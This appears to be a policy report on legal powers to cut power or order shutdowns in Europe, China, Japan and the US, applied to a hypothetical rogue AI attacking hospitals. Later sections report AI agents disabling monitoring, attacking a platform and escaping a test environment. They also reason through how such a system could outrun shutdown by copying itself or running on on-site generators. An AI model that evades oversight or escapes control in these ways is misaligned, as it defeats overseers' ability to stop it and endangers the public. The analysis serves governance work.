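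Unlike the temporary US orders to PJM, EirGrid's authority is permanent because it comes from the Irish grid code, which large users accept when they connect. A data center that refused an instruction would break its connection terms and could eventually be disconnected.

In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted a policy requiring new large data centers to provide generation or storage that can match their demand. This makes shortages less likely, but it also makes data centers less dependent on the grid, so opening the utility's breaker is less likely to stop the computers.

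| National power | Who decides | Trigger | Who must obey | Remedy for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Energy Industry Act | The transmission operator | A danger to the grid's security or reliability | Power plants, distribution companies and customers | Court review; no payment for financial loss if the cut was justified |
| Germany: Energy Security Act | The cabinet declares the emergency; the Federal Network Agency allocates electricity | A disruption or immediate danger to supply that the market cannot fix in time | Electricity companies and customers | Court review; payment for expropriation or severe hardship |
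| France: 1990 order | RTE orders cuts; prefects decide who has priority | Too little electricity, or a threat to the network | Distribution companies and directly connected customers | Administrative court; usually no payment for a short cut |
| Ireland: mandatory demand curtailment | EirGrid | A shortage that could lead to wider cuts | Large users on the transmission network | The regulator or the High Court; payment unlikely |

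### What if there is no shortage?

If the software from the Virginia and Slough examples were running in a Frankfurt data center and attacking hospitals in Germany and France, none of the four powers in the table would clearly apply.

The 2019 EU regulation does not provide this authority either. It would be circular for a German official to argue that a government ban on supplying the site makes supply "impossible" and so creates an electricity crisis, because the government's own order would have created the crisis used to justify it. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission some powers over AI models, but none over the utility's supply of electricity.

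Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". This leaves Germany free to act but gives German officials no new powers. The 2019 regulation doesn't prevent Germany from acting, because its last-resort rule covers only measures meant to relieve an electricity crisis.

Germany could use its state police laws. In Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, the police can take the measures necessary to avert a specific danger to public safety. They could order a data center's operator to switch off the servers, whether on grid power or generators. If the danger was serious and immediate and they could not stop the operator in time, they could also order the electricity company to cut the supply, even if the company had done nothing wrong. The state might then have to compensate the company. These laws do not mention data centers, so a court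 would look closely at whether a complete shutdown was proportionate, particularly if other tenants lost service.

In an emergency, when ordinary police powers are not enough, a French prefect can similarly requisition goods and services and order "any useful measure" to protect public safety. This could include making Enedis disconnect a site. Enedis' standard contract already treats shutdowns that the authorities impose for defense or public safety as events beyond its control, so the company should be less afraid of being sued. In Ireland, officials would probably have to ask the High Court for an injunction.

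Governments cannot avoid EU law just by citing national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied to a British law that made telephone and internet companies give data to the intelligence agencies, because it placed duties on private companies. The court suggested that the answer could differ if the state collected the data itself. By analogy, an order to an electricity company may be easier to challenge under EU law than a police operation inside the data center. The analogy is imperfect because an EU directive specifically protected the privacy of communications, and no comparable directive protects customers from emergency disconnection.

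France has no authority over a switch in Frankfurt, so it would have to ask Germany to act to help the French hospitals. The duty to assist under the European Parliament and Council regulation covers delivering electricity, not cutting it off. For other help, the regulation refers countries to the EU's civil protection mechanism, which coordinates voluntary aid such as rescue teams and equipment. If Germany decided the danger did not justify a shutdown, no one in Brussels could use the EU's electricity rules to overrule it.

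## How do China and Japan order users to cut consumption?

In a shortage, Chinese officials tell individual factories how much power they may use, and the state-owned grid company can enforce the limit by remote control. Japan's government can also set limits for large customers, but it enforces them with fines rather than remote control. Both governments wrote these rules for shortages, but in June 2021 officials in China's Sichuan province had power companies cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines at a time of year when the province usually has electricity to spare.

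### Orderly electricity use

China calls its rationing system "orderly electricity use." The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency, issued national rules for it in 2011. In October 2023 it replaced them with the Measures for Electric Load Management (*电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）*), which are valid for five years. They are based on the Electricity Law of 1995 and on State Council regulations about supplying electricity and running the grid.

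The 2011 rules apparently covered more than shortages. Fengdu County's *丰都县有序用电管理办法* (2013), which is based on those rules, lets officials ration power during a shortage or a "sudden incident." The 2023 definition omits sudden incidents. Officials can ration only if supply would still fall short after the province has raised generation, arranged emergency transfers and paid customers to use less.

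Most of the work happens before any shortage:

1. Each year, provincial officials and the provincial grid company draw up a rationing plan. The provincial government approves it and reports it to the NDRC.
2. City and county officials decide which users the plan will cover and how much each must cut.
3. The plan must cover at least 30% of the area's record demand, in six levels of 5% each. If that is impossible, it must include every customer who isn't protected.
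4. Officials and the grid company tell the users what to expect and hold drills before each summer and winter.
5. When the grid company forecasts a shortage, provincial officials put the plan into effect. The company then makes a schedule for each day and gives users at least one day's notice.

Suppose a province with record demand of 100,000 MW expects to need 90,000 MW tomorrow but to have only 78,000 MW available. The shortage of 12,000 MW is 13% of expected demand, which calls for an orange warning, the second highest of four. It is also 12% of record demand, so the province needs the third level of its plan, which can cut demand by up to 15,000 MW. Shenzhen's *深圳市 2024 年电力负荷管理实施方案* sets its levels the same way, with the first covering shortages of up to 5% of the city's record demand.

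Homes, hospitals, telecommunications, banks, water systems and arms factories have priority. The first to lose power are illegally built projects, industries that the government is phasing out, companies that use too much energy for what they make, and decorative lighting. The measures don't name data centers, so to get priority an operator would have to show that its site belongs to one of the protected categories.

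If a customer exceeds its limit, the grid company can reduce the customer's load remotely, and the customer bears the consequences. In a serious case that may endanger the grid, the grid company can cut off supply after reporting to the government. The control system is meant to cover every customer connected at 10 kV or above, which would include nearly all large data centers. But customers must not connect equipment to the control system if it needs power to prevent injuries or serious damage, so the system cannot switch off everything on a site.

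During a shortage, the measures require coal plants owned by factories to generate as much power as grid dispatchers order. They do not call for companies to shut down their own power plants.

### The power cuts of 2021

Coal produces most of China's electricity. In 2021 the price of coal more than doubled as industry recovered from the pandemic and mines failed to keep up with demand. The government barred most coal plants from charging more than 10% above a benchmark price, so many lost money on every unit of electricity they sold and had little reason to buy more coal. By late September, about 20 provinces were restricting electricity use, though counts varied.

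Some Chinese officials ordered cuts for reasons other than a shortage. Under a policy called "dual control," the central government set provincial targets for total energy consumption and for energy used per unit of economic output. In August the NDRC gave nine provinces its most serious warning because their energy use per unit of output had risen. Some local officials then closed factories to meet the targets before the end of the year.

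| Type of cut in September 2021 | Reason | Who chose the users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rationing | Too little electricity | Local officials, from their annual lists | Some factories in Guangdong could run only two days a week |
| Cuts to meet targets | Too much energy used that year | Local officials | Yunnan told silicon producers to limit output to 10% of August's level until December |
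| Emergency disconnection | Danger that the grid would collapse | Grid dispatchers | Homes in Liaoning lost power without warning |

The causes sometimes overlapped. Yunnan's hydroelectric dams had been short of water that year, so its order to the silicon producers probably saved scarce power as well as improving the province's energy figures.

The cuts in the northeast were the most dangerous. Liaoning was already rationing power to its factories when wind generation fell, and from September 23 dispatchers disconnected whole circuits to protect the grid, much as operators had in Texas that February. Traffic lights went out in Shenyang, the provincial capital. At a foundry in Liaoyang, ventilation stopped and 23 workers went to the hospital with gas poisoning. An annual list is little help in such an emergency. The 2023 measures provide a separate list for emergencies and do not require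 the grid company to give notice.

In October the NDRC let coal plants charge up to 20% above the benchmark, removed the limit for sales to energy-intensive industries and pressed mines to produce more. The shortages then eased, which suggests that coal and prices were their main cause.

The 2023 measures forbid officials to ration users indiscriminately in the name of energy-saving targets. This probably rules out closing every factory in a district to improve annual energy figures. Policy goals still influence rationing, however. Shanghai's *2023 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2024) calls for combining rationing with industrial restructuring and energy saving, and inefficient companies throughout China are among the first to lose power.

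China's Energy Law, in force since January 2025, gives this kind of rationing a firmer statutory basis. In a severe shortage or interruption of energy supply, governments can take charge of production, requisition fuel and supply users in order of priority. Users must obey, and the government must compensate those who suffer losses "according to law." Like the 2023 measures, these powers apply only when there is a supply problem.

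Chinese officials may now have less need to order cuts. Xinhua's *How China's grid powers through peak summer demand* (2026) describes a parts manufacturer in Chongqing that used to plan its production around summer shortages. In 2026 it ran at full capacity, helped by a new transmission line that can supply about a fifth of the city's peak demand. Xinhua is a state news agency, so it had a strong incentive to choose a favorable example.

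### Cutting power to a dangerous workplace

Another Chinese law allows power cuts even when there is no electricity shortage. Under Article 70 of the Work Safety Law, a safety regulator that finds a major hazard can order a business to stop operating or to stop using particular equipment. If the business refuses and there is a real danger of an accident, the regulator's head can approve a written notice to the electricity company to cut the business's power, and the company must cooperate. The business normally gets 24 hours' warning, but the regulator can skip this in an emergency. The regulator must have the power restored once the business has dealt with the hazard.

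The law fits a mine full of gas much better than a computer running dangerous software. Regulators would have to argue that an attack by the software on hospitals, for example, was a workplace accident. But the law expressly allows a customer's power to be cut off because of a danger inside its building, which most of the American powers do not. The regulator's first order also binds the business however it gets its electricity, so the business could not lawfully carry on by starting a generator.

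### Sichuan cuts off the bitcoin mines

On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining because of the financial risks. Mining also used a great deal of electricity. Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan soon announced measures against mining.

Sichuan had been more welcoming to bitcoin mines. Its dams produce more power in the summer rainy season than the province can easily use, and it had set up industrial zones for companies that would buy the surplus. According to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*, dozens of mines had permission to operate there in return for registering with the government and paying extra fees.

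On Friday, June 18, Sichuan's development commission and energy bureau jointly ordered power companies to stop supplying cryptocurrency mines. Ye and Feng report in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining* that the notice listed 26 companies that the Sichuan branch of State Grid, which owns most of the country's electricity network, had to close by Sunday. The commission would supervise the closures and produce daily reports on electricity use. Power companies also had to investigate their other customers, immediately cut off any mines they found, and report back by June 25.

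The mines lost power early on Sunday, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021), about two days after the order. On the Friday, the energy bureau had told Caixin Global that it was still verifying whether documents circulating online were genuine (*Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown*, 2021). A former miner later told Agence France-Presse that miners had "closed everything" (Hong Kong Free Press, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining*, 2021).

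Sichuan's order is the closest precedent for shutting down a whole class of computing by cutting its power. Nobody needed the mines' electricity that weekend or accused the mines of endangering the grid. In Chelan County, Washington, by contrast, the utility had acted against miners to protect its equipment. News reports attribute Sichuan's order to the policy decision in Beijing, not to any electricity law. The NDRC and other agencies provided a firmer basis that September, when they classed mining as an industry to eliminate, banned new projects and raised electricity prices for existing ones.

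The registered mines were easy to find because the government already had their names and State Grid supplied their power. Most of the 26 came from the official industrial zones, so the companies that had cooperated with the authorities were the first to lose power. Other mines bought power directly from small hydroelectric plants, bypassing State Grid. The Block doubted that state-owned companies would be as effective against them.

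Operators can also hide a cryptocurrency mine among ordinary computers. Inner Mongolia's measures extended to data centers, cloud computing companies and internet cafes. To find such a mine, inspectors have to check the machines or their network traffic as well as the electricity meter.

### Where the miners went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had about 46% of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2021 and none in July. The computing power devoted to bitcoin worldwide fell by about half between mid-May and early July.

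Much of the Bitcoin mining capacity that China shut down soon reappeared abroad. *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*, published by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, quotes a Global Times interview in which a Sichuan insider said miners were "scrambling to find overseas mines" for their equipment. By late August 2021, the United States' share of worldwide mining had doubled to about 35% and Kazakhstan's had risen to 18%. Worldwide computing power for mining returned to its old level by the end of the year. So many miners moved to Kazakhstan that its grid operator cut them off during a power shortage in January 2022.

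Mining did not stop in China, either. The Cambridge estimate of China's share of global mining jumped back to about 22% in September 2021. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so some had probably kept working and hidden their locations by connecting through foreign servers. In late 2025 an industry index still put China's share at about 14%.

The power cuts therefore ended open, large-scale mining in Sichuan within days, but reduced mining worldwide for only about six months. Bitcoin mining is unusually hard to shut down because miners can easily ship their machines and run them profitably almost anywhere with cheap electricity.

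### Japan's restriction of summer 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 damaged power plants along Japan's Pacific coast and caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Ten days later, about 27,000 MW of generating capacity was out of service, according to Kimura and Nishio in *Saving Electricity in a Hurry*. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) began rolling blackouts on March 14. They were so disruptive that the government looked for another way to get through the summer.

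Japan used Article 27 of the Electricity Business Act for the first time in 37 years. The article has since been renumbered and appears as Article 34 in the English text of the 2017 Act on Japanese Law Translation, a government website. If a shortage would harm the economy, living standards or the public interest, the industry minister can order customers to limit how much electricity they use, when they use it or what they use it for. The order can go only as far as the shortage requires.

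The industry ministry set out the details on May 25 in *電気事業法に基づく使用制限の具体的内容について* (2011). The restriction applied on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. to customers of TEPCO and its northern neighbor, Tohoku Electric, with contracts for at least 500 kW. The basic rule was:

limit = 85% of the customer's highest hourly demand in the same period of 2010

A factory that had peaked at 2,000 kW could therefore use up to 1,700 kW. Companies could also pool their limits, so one plant could run normally while another closed.

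The ministry exempted evacuation shelters and the area around the damaged nuclear plant, and made many smaller concessions. Hospitals did not have to cut below their 2010 peak. Waterworks had to cut by 5% and hotels by 10%. Data centers had an argument of their own, because their demand hardly changes through the day and they cannot easily move it to the night:

| How much a data center's demand varied | Required cut |
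|---|---|
| Less than 10% | None |
| 10% to less than 15% | 5% |
| 15% to less than 20% | 10% |
| 20% or more | 15% |

An intentional violation carried a fine of up to ¥1 million, then about $12,000. Each hour above the limit counted as a violation, but customers did not have to report their hourly use until 15 days after the meter reading. In buildings with tenants, the limit applied to the owner who held the electricity contract. If the tenants refused to save power, the ministry would generally not treat the violation as intentional, so a tenant in a colocation data center could have kept its servers running without anyone paying a fine.

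### What the restriction achieved

Japan had no further blackouts caused by power shortages that summer. The government ended the restriction on September 2 in the disaster areas and on September 9 in the rest of TEPCO's territory, almost two weeks early, according to a health ministry notice to hospitals, *東京電力及び東北電力管内における電気の使用制限の緩和について* (2011).

Kimura and Nishio report the government's weather-adjusted estimates of how much demand fell from 2010. Kansai, the region around Osaka, had only a voluntary target.

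| | Tokyo | Tohoku | Kansai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Large customers | 27% (compulsory) | 18% (compulsory) | 9% |
| Small businesses | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| Households | 11% | 18% | 4% |
| Total | 19% | 18% | 8% |

On TEPCO's busiest day, demand was 10,800 MW lower than the year before. TEPCO estimated that large customers accounted for about 6,000 MW of this reduction (*The breakdown of electricity consumption on the date with the peak demand*, 2011).

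The law may not explain the difference between Tokyo and Kansai, because people in Tokyo had just lived through blackouts and small businesses there cut back by 19% without being ordered to. How companies saved power is better evidence of the law's effect. Few companies would move work to the night or early morning just to be helpful, but in Kimura and Nishio's survey, half of large industrial customers in the two restricted regions did so, compared with 22% of small ones.

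Large industrial firms achieved about 40% of their reduction by generating more of their own electricity. This was legal because the restriction covered only power from the grid, and it served the government's aim of relieving the grid, whether or not the factories kept running. Large industrial customers still spent an average of ¥15 million each to comply, and 61% said the measures had harmed their business.

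The government did not repeat the restriction that winter. In its plan for the season, *今冬の電力需給対策について* (2011), it asked customers in the two worst-affected regions to cut consumption voluntarily by 5% or 10%.

### How much depends on state ownership?

State ownership helps explain how quickly Sichuan acted. The central government owns State Grid and the Communist Party chooses its leaders, so the company had little reason to hesitate over a provincial notice that Beijing supported. An American utility would have had more reason to question the order. The mine owners also had little hope that a Chinese court would intervene over a weekend.

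The rest of the Chinese system would work with private utilities. Officials anywhere could rank customers in advance, hold drills and require remote switches at large sites, and Texas already requires utilities to be able to curtail new large customers. In 2011 Japan imposed its limits on the customers of investor-owned companies. The customers had to cut their own use, so TEPCO did not have to disconnect anyone. This approach is weak because it depends on customers' willingness to obey. A ¥1 million fine and a general wish to help were enough to get car factories to comply after a national disaster, but an operator determined to keep its machines running could have paid the fine and continued.

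Public ownership does not guarantee quick obedience, because customers of American city-owned utilities have a constitutional right to object. Sichuan's officials could act in two days because they controlled the power company and faced almost no legal resistance. Buying its utilities would give a government that control but would not remove the legal resistance.

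## Could these powers be used to shut down dangerous AI hardware?

Most American powers over electricity could not lawfully be used to shut down a dangerous AI system while the grid was working normally, and cutting grid power would often leave the system's computers running. A court or a governor could instead order the company that operates the computers to shut them down, which has a better chance of working. Police could enter the site if lives were in immediate danger.

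### A one-gigawatt test case

Suppose an American AI company based in California runs a data center in Virginia that uses 1,000 MW. The grid supplies 600 MW through a dedicated substation, and on-site gas turbines continuously supply the other 400 MW. Diesel generators with 24 hours of fuel can replace the grid supply. The region has plenty of electricity. An AI system at the site starts ignoring its instructions and breaks into hospital computers, and the company refuses to stop it.

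If the utility opens the substation's breakers, batteries carry the computers until the diesel generators start. The turbines keep running because the wires between them and the computers are on the company's side of the breakers. Without the grid, the turbines and generators have to hold the site's frequency steady on their own. If the controls handle this badly, a sudden cut could black out the whole site and stop the computers. Officials can't rely on this, since the company bought the batteries and controls to prevent it.

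Large diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour:

fuel for one day = 600 MW × 24 hours × 70 gallons = about 1 million gallons

A tanker truck holds about 9,000 gallons, so after the first day the site would need a delivery every 13 minutes. Stopping the trucks would soon stop the diesel generators, but the turbines would keep running because their gas comes through a pipeline. A common rack of 72 AI chips draws about 130 kW, or perhaps 160 kW with cooling. The turbines alone could run about 2,500 of these racks, and the company could reserve them for the dangerous system.

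### Which powers would work if the company refuses?

The times in this table are rough estimates that assume officials already have their evidence.

| Power | Is the trigger met? | Who would receive the order? | Would the computing stop? | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's load shedding | No | The utility | No | Less than 1 |
| Section 202(c) | No | The utility, perhaps the generators' owner | No | 6–24 |
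| Section 215A | Only if the AI threatens the grid | The utility, arguably the AI company | Only if the order binds the company | 6–24 |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful, and the power may have lapsed | The AI company | Yes, if it obeys | 24 or more |
| IEEPA | Probably not | The AI company | Yes, if it obeys | 24 or more |
| Export controls | Possibly | The AI company | No, but foreign users lose access | 1–7 |
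| President's constitutional power | Doubtful | The utility or federal personnel | Only if personnel enter the site | 1–12 |
| Governor's disaster powers | Probably | The utility, fuel suppliers and the AI company | Yes, if the state can enforce the order | 3–12 |
| Utility tariff, at the governor's request | Probably | The utility | No | 3–6 |
| Court order | Probably | The AI company | Yes, if it obeys or officers enforce the order | 5–24 |
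| Police entry | Only if lives are in immediate danger | Staff at the site | Yes | 2–12 |

Thousands of chips training one model can pause and resume together, so a gigawatt site's demand might swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. A grid operator could cut the site off if the swings threatened the grid, but the swings are unrelated to the hospitals.

Under section 202(c), the energy secretary could argue that a system able to break into hospitals may soon break into power plants and cause a shortage. The secretary would need evidence of that danger, and the section would still authorize only measures that supply power. The section also offers no good way to stop the turbines, because states decide which generation must shut down, as the D.C. Circuit noted in the Michigan case.

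Assigning the site's computing to defense work under the Defense Production Act would be reckless even if the military were short of computing, because a hostile program might control the machines. Under IEEPA, the President could argue that foreign customers have an interest in the service, but the statute requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the threat here originates in Virginia. The President's constitutional power to repel attacks is also a poor fit for an American company's malfunctioning software.

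The governor has a better argument because Virginia's disaster law covers the use and distribution of fuel, services and other resources. The governor could order diesel suppliers to stop deliveries and the AI company to stop the system. The company would argue that the legislature meant to cover scarce supplies, not computing. The governor would also have trouble closing an interstate gas pipeline, which is under federal authority, though closing a local gas company's valve would be easier.

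If the company ignored a court order, officers might have to enter the site. If lives were in immediate danger, police might not need to wait for a judge. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court let officers enter a home without a warrant to prevent injury. That reasoning could plausibly extend to a data center, but the patients in danger would be somewhere else, and police would need good evidence that this site was responsible.

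Federal agents could also ask a judge for a warrant to seize computers used in a crime. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional intrusions, so it may not cover a program that breaks into a hospital without anyone intending it. The case is stronger once the company knows about the attacks and deliberately lets them continue.

### Stopping the generators or their fuel

Several federal laws allow officials to stop generators or gas supplies quickly, but each has its own trigger:

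- Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a polluter to stop when its emissions pose an imminent and substantial danger. The danger would have to come from the exhaust.
- The Transportation Department can shut down a hazardous pipeline without first holding a hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. The hazard would have to come from the pipeline.
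- The Natural Gas Policy Act lets the President allocate gas in a severe shortage. There is no shortage here.

If officials used one of these laws to shut down dangerous AI hardware but cited dirty exhaust as the reason, a court might block the order. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason was contrived.

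Even with legal authority, officers would need to know what to switch off. The turbines, diesel generators and batteries each have their own controls. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the door, but many operators avoid installing one because an accidental press would stop everything. Officers would probably need help from the site's engineers, or at least its wiring diagrams.

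### If the company cooperates

A willing company can stop its AI much faster than officials can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Models have no internet connection during training, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, training stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

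OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is connected to every job in which OpenAI's researchers run a model, and the company designed it so that the models stop if it fails. Using it is far more precise than opening a circuit breaker, which would also stop harmless jobs and could destroy evidence held in the computers' memory.

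The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem, and a halt system works only if a person or a reliable monitor triggers it. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July 2026 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has also found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

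An AI system might also interfere with the software meant to stop it. This is the best reason to keep a physical way of cutting power, including power from generators. The company controls its own breakers, so it could cut the power without a government order.

### If the AI is attacking the grid

Suppose the system attacks PJM's control computers instead of hospitals. PJM and the utilities can block its internet traffic to their networks without an order. They can also disconnect the site if necessary to keep the grid stable. Section 215A becomes the best choice for a federal order, but it raises the question of whether an AI can commit a "malicious act," which Congress probably did not consider in 2015.

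The word "malicious" normally implies that someone meant harm, and the company may not have. The government could argue that the system was deliberately damaging the grid, or that the company acted maliciously by refusing to stop the attack once it learned of it. The company would call the attack a malfunction, which the section doesn't cover. A judge would probably be reluctant to block an order during a real attack on the grid, but the company's argument could matter afterward.

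Some features of the procedure would help in a case like this. The eCFR allows the Department of Energy to share classified information temporarily with key staff at companies that receive an order, so a utility could learn why it must disconnect a major customer. The department can also demand a detailed account of how each company complied. A company can petition at any time to end the order by showing that the emergency is over and that it has taken the required measures.

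The secretary should reduce the supply in stages, because suddenly losing 600 MW of load could disturb a grid already under attack. The order would also need to require the AI company to shut down its turbines, generators and computers. The company could still dispute whether it is a "user" of the grid.

### If copies are running in several countries

If one American company runs every copy of a dangerous AI, a US court can order it to stop all of them, including those abroad, because the court has authority over the company wherever its computers are. This is much simpler than asking each country's government to cut power to the sites there.

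It's harder if the copies are running on computers that the company does not control. Suppose there are ten sites, and officials have a 90% chance of stopping each one within a day, independently of the others:

chance of stopping all ten = 0.9¹⁰ = about 35%

Meanwhile, the AI system could move to other hardware. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes, less time than almost every legal power in the table would take.

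Each government would have to use its own law. Police in Hesse could order a site in Frankfurt to shut down, and Britain could probably make emergency regulations. Another option in Britain is clause 43 of the cybersecurity bill, which covers national-security directions to regulated companies. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed letting ministers require companies to disable hardware, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must have a contact available around the clock, mainly to help with investigations and evidence, but the convention doesn't oblige them to shut down a data center because another country asks.

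### The order that took two models offline

The federal government has come closest to shutting down an AI system through an export-control order. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure that it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 12:25 a.m., Fortune (2026) was reporting that access was off and that the ban covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees.

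The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied within about seven hours. The directive restricted who could use the models but did not require anyone to turn off a computer. American employees could presumably have kept running both models inside the company.

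Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison (2026). Hundreds of millions of people used the product, and the government took it offline for more than two weeks under an export law.

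### What the AI laws allow

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents, and they have 24 hours to do so if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't let officials order a shutdown, but a large developer that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise in the plan to stop a dangerous model could become enforceable.

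New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Like the other state law, it relies on disclosure and fines, so neither would stop the Virginia data center.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a company that refuses. The Commission could use this power to remove the test-case system from the European market even though its computers are in Virginia. But the power applies to products, so a company that withdrew a model from sale could keep running it privately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the Act, notes that the company's separate safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Companies and regulators may therefore disagree about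 when a model is dangerous enough to stop.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, could lead to a broader order. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law and is a public nuisance. Xinhua reports that he is seeking binding orders to end the alleged practices, along with civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

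A court order would matter much more than the penalties. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be only $400,000, although it could count them differently. Bonta is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, not for a data center to close, but a similar suit could ask the court to stop one dangerous system.

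In the test case, a California court could order the company to stop the system in Virginia because the company is based in California. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that requires a company to take new steps, but not one that forbids it from continuing what it is already doing. An order not to run the model could therefore take effect sooner than an order to install better safeguards.

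### How nuclear and aviation regulators order a halt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately if public health or safety requires it. The company running the reactor can ask for the order to be lifted by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion" rather than adequate evidence, but must comply in the meantime. In March 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for more than two years.

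The commission does this by ordering the operator to shut down the reactor, not by cutting the plant's grid power. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, so cutting the power could make it more dangerous.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can likewise ground aircraft without notice in an emergency. If it suspends an airline's certificate on that basis, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The Board has five days to decide.

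Legal authority does not guarantee quick action. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, and China grounded the model the next day. The FAA first said it had no basis to do the same, then grounded the model on March 13.

Both regulators have advantages that no American AI regulator has. Reactors and airlines need a federal license to operate, so the government already knows who runs them. The agencies employ inspectors who understand the machines and have learned from decades of accidents what to look for. An official who had the power to halt AI systems but lacked similar expertise would depend on companies' own reports.

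### Proposals for an AI shutdown power

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The main federal proposal is now the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The table compares it with the British amendment Sobel proposed.

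| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has happened outside testing, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A compromised computer network, partly caused by AI, that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Decision-maker | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A minister |
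| On-site power | The AI company must obey, but the bill does not mention electricity | The data center's operator must obey, and officials can turn off systems if it doesn't |
| Compensation | None mentioned | The High Court can order it after officials step in |
| Review | The secretary reconsiders within five days; the company can also go to the D.C. Circuit | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court can cancel officials' measures |
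| Protection against misuse | The action must be proportionate, and Congress gets a report; no expiry date | The minister must give reasons; no expiry date |

The American bill would apply to the test case if the company earned at least $500 million a year from the system, offered it to outside customers and had trained it with enough computing power to meet the bill's threshold. The secretary could then order the company to shut the system down, whatever its power source. Disobeying could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If the site earned $30 million a day and stopping saved only $2 million of that in running costs, the company would lose $28 million a day by obeying, which is more than the penalty. The government could also ask a court for an order, which would be much riskier to defy.

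The bill has other weaknesses. It covers companies that offer the technology to others, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited an OpenAI model that went beyond its cybersecurity test environment. A company could argue that such an incident happened during testing, while the government would answer that the test ended when the model escaped. A technical defect that the company fixes within 30 days also doesn't count as a violation, so a company whose shutdown system failed in an emergency might avoid punishment.

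Like the aviation law, the bill gives a company 48 hours to object and the official five days to respond. But the secretary who issued the order also reviews it, and if the secretary doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal. An independent reviewer, as in aviation, would be a better check.

Sobel's amendment deals more directly with on-site power, but its compensation rule is odd. It provides for the High Court to award compensation after officials step in because they believe an operator is breaking the rules, but offers nothing to an operator that obeys the original order, even if the minister was wrong.

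Other proposals in Congress would not stop a system that is already running. The Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to powerful models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed pausing construction of new AI data centers (*The AI Infrastructure Clash*).

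### The case against a shutdown authority

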